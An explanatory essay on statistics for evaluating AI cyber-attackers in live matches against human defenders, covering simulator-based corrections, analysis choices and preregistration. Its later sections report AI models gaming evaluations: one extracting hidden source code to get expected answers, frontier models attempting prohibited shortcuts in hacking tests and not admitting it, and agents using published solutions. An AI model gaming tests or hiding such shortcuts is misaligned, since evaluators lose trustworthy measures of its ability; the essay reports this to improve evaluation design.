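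Cross-fitting wastes information, but using the same matches to estimate both the weight and the average can make intervals too narrow. The usual variance formula treats the estimated weight as known, so the interval is always narrower than the one from live data alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labelled examples, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time. The claim in *PPI++* that the method always improves on ordinary intervals holds only for large samples.

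With 12 matches, a weight of 0.5 fixed in advance is a sensible choice. It is optimal if the correlation between simulated and live results is 0.5 and their variances are equal. If the correlation is zero, using this weight loses the equivalent of about two matches. If it is 0.8, the optimal weight would have added the equivalent of about six more.

Chen and colleagues point out that when the organiser compares two attackers, A and B, on the same teams, the relevant correlation is between the live difference and the simulated difference in their results. A simulated defender that is 20 points too easy for both attackers does not harm the comparison. The simulated results help only if they predict which teams A beats and B does not.

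### Why the correlation can't be very high

For yes-or-no outcomes at a 50% success rate, a correlation of 0.5 means the live and simulated results agree in 75% of conditions, and 0.8 means they agree in 90%. Two live matches against the same team may agree less often than that.

Luck in the live matches limits how much simulated runs can help. In the invented variance components used earlier for dividing matches, teams, networks and their interaction accounted for 0.10 of a total variance of 0.25, and the rest was mainly luck. Even a simulator that predicted the attacker's true success rate in every condition would explain only that 40% of the variance, so its correlation with single live results would be √0.4, or 0.63. Twelve live matches combined with that simulator would give at most the precision of 20 live matches alone. Matching the precision of 33 would require lasting differences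 between conditions to account for 64% of the variance.

One simulated run per condition can't reach even this ceiling, because luck affects the simulated result too. If the simulated defender were a perfect copy of the human team, single runs would have a correlation of 0.4 with the live results, and 12 live matches would be as informative as 14 without simulation. Averaging many simulated runs per condition removes that noise, but each run costs money.

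At the published price of $168 for an attacker's run on Zero Energy, 112 simulated runs would cost about $19,000, roughly the price of four live matches. If 100 of those runs were on unpaired conditions and 12 on paired ones, and the correlation were 0.5, the 12 live matches would be as precise as a little over 15 without simulation. The organiser would do slightly better to buy four more live matches. At a correlation of 0.8, the same runs would make the 12 matches as precise as 28, so simulation would be much better value. With cheaper attackers or shorter runs, simulation would break even at a lower correlation.

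### Simulated data as a discounted prior

A Bayesian analyst can instead treat the simulated results as prior evidence and count each one as a fraction of a live match. This approach doesn't require paired conditions, so it can use old simulated runs. For the 200 wins in 400 simulated matches and 3 wins in 12 live ones, the estimate depends on that fraction as follows.

| Value of one simulated match, in live matches | Total weight of the simulated data | Estimated success rate |
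|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 matches | 25% |
| 0.01 | 4 matches | 31% |
| 0.03 | 12 matches | 38% |
| 0.1 | 40 matches | 44% |
| 1 | 400 matches | 49% |

Discounting the simulated runs reduces the bias they introduce but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose A's true success rate is 30% against people and 50% against the simulated defender. If a discount of 0.03 gives the live and simulated data equal weight, the estimate averages 40%, which is 10 points too high. The bias shrinks with more live matches and grows with more simulated ones at the same discount.

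A biased estimate can still be closer to the truth on average if it is much less variable. With a true rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.5, the estimate with a discount of 0.03 has a smaller average squared error than the corrected estimate when the gap is below about 19 points. But the organiser doesn't know the gap, and the Bayesian interval doesn't account for it.

Somebody therefore has to choose how much to discount the simulated results, and the choice may decide the conclusion. A developer that wants its model to look harmless could choose a tough simulated defender and hardly discount its results. An independent statistician should set the discount before the live matches, based on earlier comparisons between the simulator and people, and report how the estimate changes with other values. Estimating the discount from the data doesn't help much, because twelve live matches would reveal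 a significant conflict between rates of 30% and 50% only about a quarter of the time.

Bayesian analysts don't have to choose between discounting and correcting. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) combines the weighted correction with its own Bayesian methods.

### What imperfect simulators have saved in robotics

The closest working example comes from robotics, where physical trials are also scarce. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested two robot policies on picking up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and repeated the trials in a physics simulator. Each analysis used 60 randomly chosen objects with both real and simulated results, plus hundreds of other objects in simulation only.

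| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only on picking up a tomato | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | about −0.05 | none |

With the best weight, the formula for ample simulation predicts savings of about 52% and 35% in the first two rows. The actual savings were smaller partly because Badithela and colleagues fixed the weight at 1 and used wider intervals that are valid for any sample size. Their caution was justified, because in their simulated tests a control-variate method without that guarantee became less reliable as they added simulation.

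The general policy succeeded more often from the three easier positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The same problem would arise with an attacker that wins or loses nearly every live match, because there would be little variation for a simulator to explain.

The researchers also took several steps to raise the correlation. For the tomato policy, they averaged five real trials and 100 simulated ones for each object, which removed much of the luck from both sets of results. An organiser of live matches could afford to run many simulated matches for each hospital, but five live matches against each of 60 hospitals would be far beyond any likely budget. The researchers took their extra simulated objects from a separate library and filtered them to resemble the real ones, so the two groups were not strictly samples from one population.

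Research on self-driving cars shows how much a better simulator can help. *Sim2Val* (2025) reports correlations above 0.9 between simulated and real results, and a variance reduction of up to 82.9%. In one case, 138 paired samples gave the same precision as 807 real samples alone. The simulator built each scene from a recording of a real drive. Organisers of live matches have no comparable recording that would let them replay how a hospital's night shift would have reacted to a different attack.

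The correction can also work with early stopping. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines scaled simulator results with anytime-valid tests for robots.

### Ways to ruin the correction

**Tuning the simulator on the same matches.** If the organiser adjusts the simulated defender until it reproduces all 12 live results, the average paired difference and its variance are both zero. The corrected estimate then equals the raw simulated average, with a tiny standard error, even though the simulator matches only those 12 conditions and may be as wrong as before about the other 400. The organiser should tune on earlier exercises, or tune one version on six matches and correct it with the other six, then swap the halves. Badithela and colleagues tuned the lighting in their simulator for the robot's success in simulation, not for agreement with the real trials.

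An attacker trained against simulated defenders may learn habits of the software that people don't share. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026), for example, trains an attacker over thousands of episodes in a simulated company network defended by one particular set of AI agents. If the attacker stays fixed during the exercise, the paired difference still removes the bias, but an attacker that wins almost every simulated match produces results that vary too little to help predict live ones. If the attacker keeps learning, the 400 runs and the 12 paired runs involve different attackers, so the correction itself is biased. Resetting the attacker before every run prevents this. Simulated defenders can also have weaknesses with no human counterpart, such as the instructions on a shared computer that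 an AI attacker read in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

The gap between simulated and human defenders depends on the attacker, so a correction estimated from earlier attackers may be wrong for a new one. Suppose three earlier attackers did better against the simulated defender than against people by 5, 10 and 30 points. The average gap is 15 points, but a 95% prediction interval for a fourth attacker's gap, based on Student's t distribution, extends about 66 points on either side. A new model that moves faster or hides better needs its own live matches.

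The game in *Bounded Reasoning* suggests that the gap between human and automated defenders can easily change direction. People protected more data than either automated defender in the first ten rounds, did worse in the next ten, and were ahead again in the last twenty. The attacker's moves became less random over the same period. A correction based on the first ten rounds would have had the wrong sign for the next ten. The differences were small and the results overlapped heavily, so this is an illustration, not firm evidence. Aref and colleagues also found that people were more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure. The automated defenders lacked this habit, so they can offer an attacker different openings than people do, even when their average scores are similar.

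### Has anyone measured the correlation for cyber defenders?

No published study appears to have done so. Such a study would need many conditions, and in each one a human team and a simulated team would face the same attacker.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) come closest in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. An automated tool called Lore attacked a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours while simulated employees generated ordinary activity. The defender could switch machines off or isolate them, and was penalized for both intrusions and disruption. Five people with experience of log analysis had lower total penalties than any of the automated defenders. The best reinforcement-learning agents came nearest to them, and all the automated defenders handled false alarms worse than the people did.

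A simple rule-based defender effectively blocked Lore but reacted to every alert, which badly disrupted the network. Its ranking against people could therefore depend on whether the judge counts only successful intrusions or also the disruption caused by stopping them. With one network and five people, the study shows that a gap exists but can't show how well software predicts which teams an attacker will beat.

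The correction also depends heavily on the type of software used as the defender. Shaikh and colleagues cite a comparison in the simulated network they used, in which teams of language-model defenders averaged −2,547 points and teams trained by reinforcement learning averaged −493.

*Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017) attributed slow progress in modelling human defenders to the lack of a unified theory and of reliable data about their decisions. Language models can now play the defender without such a theory, but checking them against people still requires reliable data about human decisions.

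Correlations between averages are easier to obtain than session-level correlations, but they can mislead because the corrected estimate needs a simulator that predicts individual sessions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six robot policies on 90 matched sessions each, and the simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulator ranks policies correctly, but a simulator could get every policy's average right and still be useless for predicting individual sessions.

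A single exercise can't show how much the simulated runs help either. If 12 paired conditions gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8, which covers everything from no benefit to a large one. With 50 pairs it would run from about 0.26 to 0.68. Organisers could reach 50 by pooling several exercises, if all of them used the same simulated defender and recorded its results before the live matches began.

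## Analysis choices and preregistration

The organiser has to decide what counts as a success, which matches to leave out and how to analyse the rest. Each decision can change the result, and an organiser who makes them after seeing the scores can end up with a favourable result without meaning to.

### Twenty-four analyses of one exercise

In another invented version of the 24-match exercise, one attacker plays four matches against each of six teams, and the organiser tests whether its true success rate is above 10%. The attacker reaches its goal within the rules in five matches, three against one team and two against another. An outage ends two other matches, and in two more the attacker reaches its goal only by breaking the rules. These four matches are against the other four teams, one each.

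The organiser could define success as reaching the goal, as reaching it unnoticed (three matches) or as taking control of any protected machine (seven matches, all against the same two teams). It could count the outages as failures or drop them, and do the same with the rule-breaking matches. It could use the match or the team as the unit of analysis. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses. The table shows their p-values.

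| Definition of success | Matches as units, all 24 | Matches as units, outages or rule-breaking dropped (22 left) | Matches as units, both dropped (20 left) | Teams as units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal unnoticed | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Reached the goal | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Controlled a protected machine | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.18 |

The team analyses don't depend on which matches the organiser drops, because the attacker had no fair wins against the four teams involved. Five of the 24 analyses have p-values below 0.05, and all five treat matches as independent.

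If the attacker's true rate were 10% and the 24 analyses were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The analyses are far from independent, because they mostly use the same matches. If the test statistics followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.8 between any two, the probability would be about 20%, and with a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 14%. Both are still about three to four times the 5% false positive rate of a single test.

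### Why running only one analysis doesn't help

The organiser may never run most of these analyses. Suppose the first one, with all 24 matches, gives a p-value of 0.09. The organiser then drops two matches that ended in outages, which is reasonable. The two rule-breaking matches don't seem a fair test of skill either, so the organiser drops those as well and reports 0.04. If the attacker had been winning when the outages struck, the organiser might have found equally good reasons to keep the outage matches.

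*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes the problem of computing a single test when different data would have led to a different test. It distinguishes this from "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. Each choice seems forced once the researcher has seen the data. But a p-value describes what would happen over repetitions of the whole study, including the analyses the researcher would have chosen had the data been different. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) therefore describes the untaken paths as additional tests that raise the false-positive rate.

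Gelman and Loken illustrate the problem with two psychology papers from 2013 on how women's behaviour changes over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Both reported significant results, and neither team had registered its rules in advance. Researchers facing this criticism often reply that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data showed. Gelman and Loken ask why, in that case, they didn't write the analysis down beforehand.

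One standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of possible tests. In the invented exercise that gives 0.05/24 = 0.0021, and the smallest p-value, 0.0024, is just above it. This correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap as much as these do, and it requires an honest count of the analyses the organiser might have run.

### How to score a match in which the attacker cheats

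The rule for scoring cheating can matter more than any other analysis choice. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Excluding these attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

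METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. It can also overstate the ability of a model that mostly cheats when it is stuck, just as dropping halted matches can bias a success rate.

Organisers of live matches should expect the same problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models it examined sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in tests of hacking skill. AISI examined 475 runs of each model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If an attacker tried a prohibited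 shortcut in 10% of live matches, the probability of at least one attempt in 24 matches would be 92%.

AISI treats its cheating rates as lower limits because it searched the logs with a language model, which may have missed cases. Asking an AI attacker whether it cheated can't replace reading the logs, because the models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence, since The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for 87% of the actions that AISI classified as cheating.

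Live matches need rules that protect the measurement, such as a ban on reading the judge's files. Unlike puzzles on an empty network, they also need rules that protect people, such as a ban on sending fake emails to the defenders' families. An attacker that wins by breaking the first kind of rule has shown nothing about intrusion, because a real criminal has no judge's files to read, so that match should count as a failure. If the attacker breaks the second kind, which a real criminal could also do, the judge should halt the match, and the report should describe what happened as well as score it.

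### Reporting the best run

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows how several choices can combine in one results table. Before testing any defenders, the researchers sent AI attackers into Dante, a Hack The Box training network with 15 machines and 27 flags, for about eight hours at a time. The table gives the best run for each combination of model and agent set-up. For Claude Opus 4.5 working as a single agent, the best of ten runs captured 8 flags. Eight of the ten runs ended early with at most one flag because connections were lost and software hung.

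The remaining run captured at most 8 flags, so the average over all ten is at most 2.4. If we drop the eight interrupted runs, the other two average between 4 and 8. The same experiment could therefore yield a score anywhere from about 1 to 8, depending on how the researchers treat failed infrastructure and whether they report the best run or the average.

Choosing the best run also favours whichever attacker had the most attempts. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of two about 0.6. The best run can support a claim that a system can succeed at least once, provided the report says how many attempts it took, but it should not be used to estimate a success rate or compare attackers.

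The highest score in the table, 19 flags, came from a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents that had found published solutions online. The researchers invalidated the run and verified 14 flags as legitimate, the same number that a single agent captured. The team would have looked clearly better than one agent with all 19 flags, but the researchers concluded that it showed no advantage with 14.

Later work can also leave out such choices when it cites a result. In the attack-and-defence contest on Hack The Box, the result depended on whether a fix had to keep services fully available, but *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites the contest only as finding no significant difference between attack and defence.

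### Twenty-nine teams, one dataset

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) studied how much honest experts can disagree about the same data. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, used the same records to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players, 3,147 referees and 146,028 player–referee pairs. Each team chose its own method, commented on other teams' methods without seeing their results, and could then revise its own.

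The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor the other teams' ratings of their methods explained the spread.

The range overstates the disagreement. The two highest estimates had extremely wide intervals, and 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. Most teams roughly agreed on the size of the effect but not on whether it was significant, partly because they handled repeated observations of the same players and referees differently. Twelve of the 15 teams that modelled this grouping with random effects or similar terms found a significant effect, compared with four of the eight that used clustered standard errors. Matches against the same team create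 the same problem of repeated observations.

The teams also used 21 different sets of control variables, such as a player's position or age. An organiser who assigns attackers to teams at random needs far fewer control variables, so a live exercise leaves less room for this kind of disagreement. But its results are more fragile, because reclassifying one of 24 matches changes the success rate by about four percentage points.

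### A preregistration for the 24-match exercise

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before seeing the data. The Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* describes it as making "a time-stamped, immutable record". Medicine adopted the practice earlier than psychology. According to *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a 1997 US law first required researchers to enter certain drug trials in a registry. The record should specify the primary outcome and the method of analysis so that researchers have no room to adjust the results.

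The table shows what an organiser might register for the invented exercise, with six hospital IT departments that each defend four networks once.

| Item | What the organiser writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Against hospital IT departments with no security staff at night, the attacker wins more than 25% of matches on average on these four networks. |
| Unit | The department. The organiser draws six at random from a list of 40 and assumes a correlation of 0.2 between matches against the same one. |
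| Primary outcome | The attacker submits the contents of a file on the patient records server within 8 hours. Steps completed and service downtime are secondary. |
| Judging rule | Two judges read the full logs separately, without knowing the running score. A third settles disagreements. |
| Exclusions | None. A win by a prohibited shortcut counts as a failure. A match that an outage or a safety halt ends early counts against whichever conclusion the organiser is testing. |
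| AI version and tuning budget | The exact model version, scaffold code, prompts and token limit, after at most 60 practice runs on other networks. Nothing changes after the first live match. |
| Stopping rule | All 24 matches, then one analysis. Nobody releases scores before the last match. |
| Decision | 12 or more wins support the claim, 0 or 1 count against it, and 2 to 11 leave it open. |

The last row is calculated from the assumptions in the other rows. If team success rates follow a beta distribution, an attacker with a true average of exactly 25% has about a 3% chance of winning 12 or more matches and about a 3% chance of winning one or none. If the correlation were 0.4, a single win would no longer count against the claim, so the organiser should register a second calculation with that value.

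To write this row, the organiser must check that some result could count against the claim. A claim that the attacker wins more than 10% of matches would fail this check, because even if the attacker lost all 24 matches against six teams, an average win rate of 15% would remain plausible. The row also shows in advance how little the exercise may settle, since an attacker with a true win rate of 50% would reach 12 wins only a little more than half the time. An organiser who finds that unacceptable can still change the design at this stage.

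The registration should describe the attacker's tuning budget in as much detail as the analysis. An attacker adjusted over 500 practice runs may be much stronger than the same model with a standard prompt, and readers can't interpret a win or a loss without knowing which one played. Some developers also update a model without changing its name, so the registration should give the identifier of a fixed version, if one is available.

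### Keeping the scenarios secret

A public registration can't include the networks, because developers could tune the attacker to them and the teams could prepare. The organiser can instead publish a **cryptographic hash** of the network files and use it to prove afterwards that the networks didn't change. A hash is a short string that a standard formula, such as SHA-256, computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

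The organiser:

1. puts the network's build files, the answer key and the judging guide into a single archive;
2. adds a long random string and computes the hash of the whole archive;
3. publishes the hash in the registration before the first match;
4. releases the archive after the last match, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

Without the random string, if the organiser were choosing among eight known networks, an outsider could hash all eight and see which one matched. The organiser also has to keep the exact archive, since compressing the same files again may change the hash.

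A hash has two weaknesses. An organiser could publish hashes of several plans and reveal only the one that gives the most flattering results, so the organiser should state in the registration how many plans exist. An organiser who dislikes the results could also keep the archive private. Ordinary registrations that can stay private share this second weakness, as *The paper is the preregistration of the replication* points out about AsPredicted, a website for registering studies.

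A copy in **escrow** solves the second problem. The organiser deposits the archive with an independent body, such as a university or an auditor, which releases it on an agreed date whatever the results. Escrow also suits networks with real, unpatched weaknesses, because the independent body can check that the matches followed the plan without publishing the files.

### What preregistration can't fix

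In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a scientist who develops computational models of learning and reasoning explains their reservations about preregistration as a record of how research unfolds. Preparing an AI attacker is similarly exploratory. Its developers try a prompt, read the logs, change a tool and try again, and they can't list those steps beforehand.

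Developers can keep tuning the attacker before the live matches, as long as tuning and testing use different matches. They can explore freely on practice networks, and the registration only has to specify when they will stop. If they learn something important during the live matches, they can report it as exploratory and test it in the next exercise. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* makes the same distinction between planned and unplanned work, and adds that respecting both the plan and what happened takes judgment. With only 24 matches, organisers will be strongly tempted to adjust the attacker after a bad first week. An organiser who does so should treat the adjusted attacker as a new one, with its own, smaller set of matches.

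Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) make a more basic criticism in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*. They argue that the value of a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and that registering a poor model does not improve it. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories. Two of them, Donkin and Szollosi, argue in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that preregistration is not a sign of good science.

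The first part of this criticism is correct for live matches, because preregistering an analysis that treats 24 matches against one team as independent makes a wrong analysis look rigorous. The second part seems too pessimistic here. In the invented exercise, filling in the decision row exposed an untestable claim and a weak design before anyone had paid for a match. Lakens (2025) cites a survey in which researchers named time as the main barrier to preregistration, but a few days of writing cost little compared with more than $100,000 of defenders' time.

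Preregistration can work well for the limited purpose of showing that the result didn't influence the choice of analysis. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* defends it as a practical way to keep the data from influencing the analyst, while agreeing with most of the critics' arguments.

Preregistration doesn't show that another reasonable analysis would have agreed. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that their 29 teams would have disagreed just as much if each had registered its plan first. To address this, the organiser can run a **multiverse analysis**, which tries every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results together. METR did this for a single choice when it published three time horizons, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions further work on how modelling assumptions affect these estimates.

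The 24 analyses in the invented exercise's multiverse analysis use the same data, so they are not 24 separate pieces of evidence, and "5 of 24 were significant" is not a useful summary. The organiser should look for the choice that changes the conclusion. Here it is the unit of analysis, since no definition of success or exclusion rule gives a significant result when teams are the units. For a claim about teams in general, the 12 analyses that treat matches as independent are wrong and should be left out. Including poor analyses can make a solid result look fragile or, as here, a weak one look promising, so the organiser should register the list of reasonable analyses as well as the main one.

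Neither remedy changes people's incentives. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz) argues that preregistration makes it harder to manipulate an analysis but doesn't change scientists' incentives. Commercial incentives may be stronger. OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says that the review concerned confidentiality and didn't alter its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Public registration would not remove such a right, but it would let outsiders know that an exercise had been planned, even if the results never appeared.
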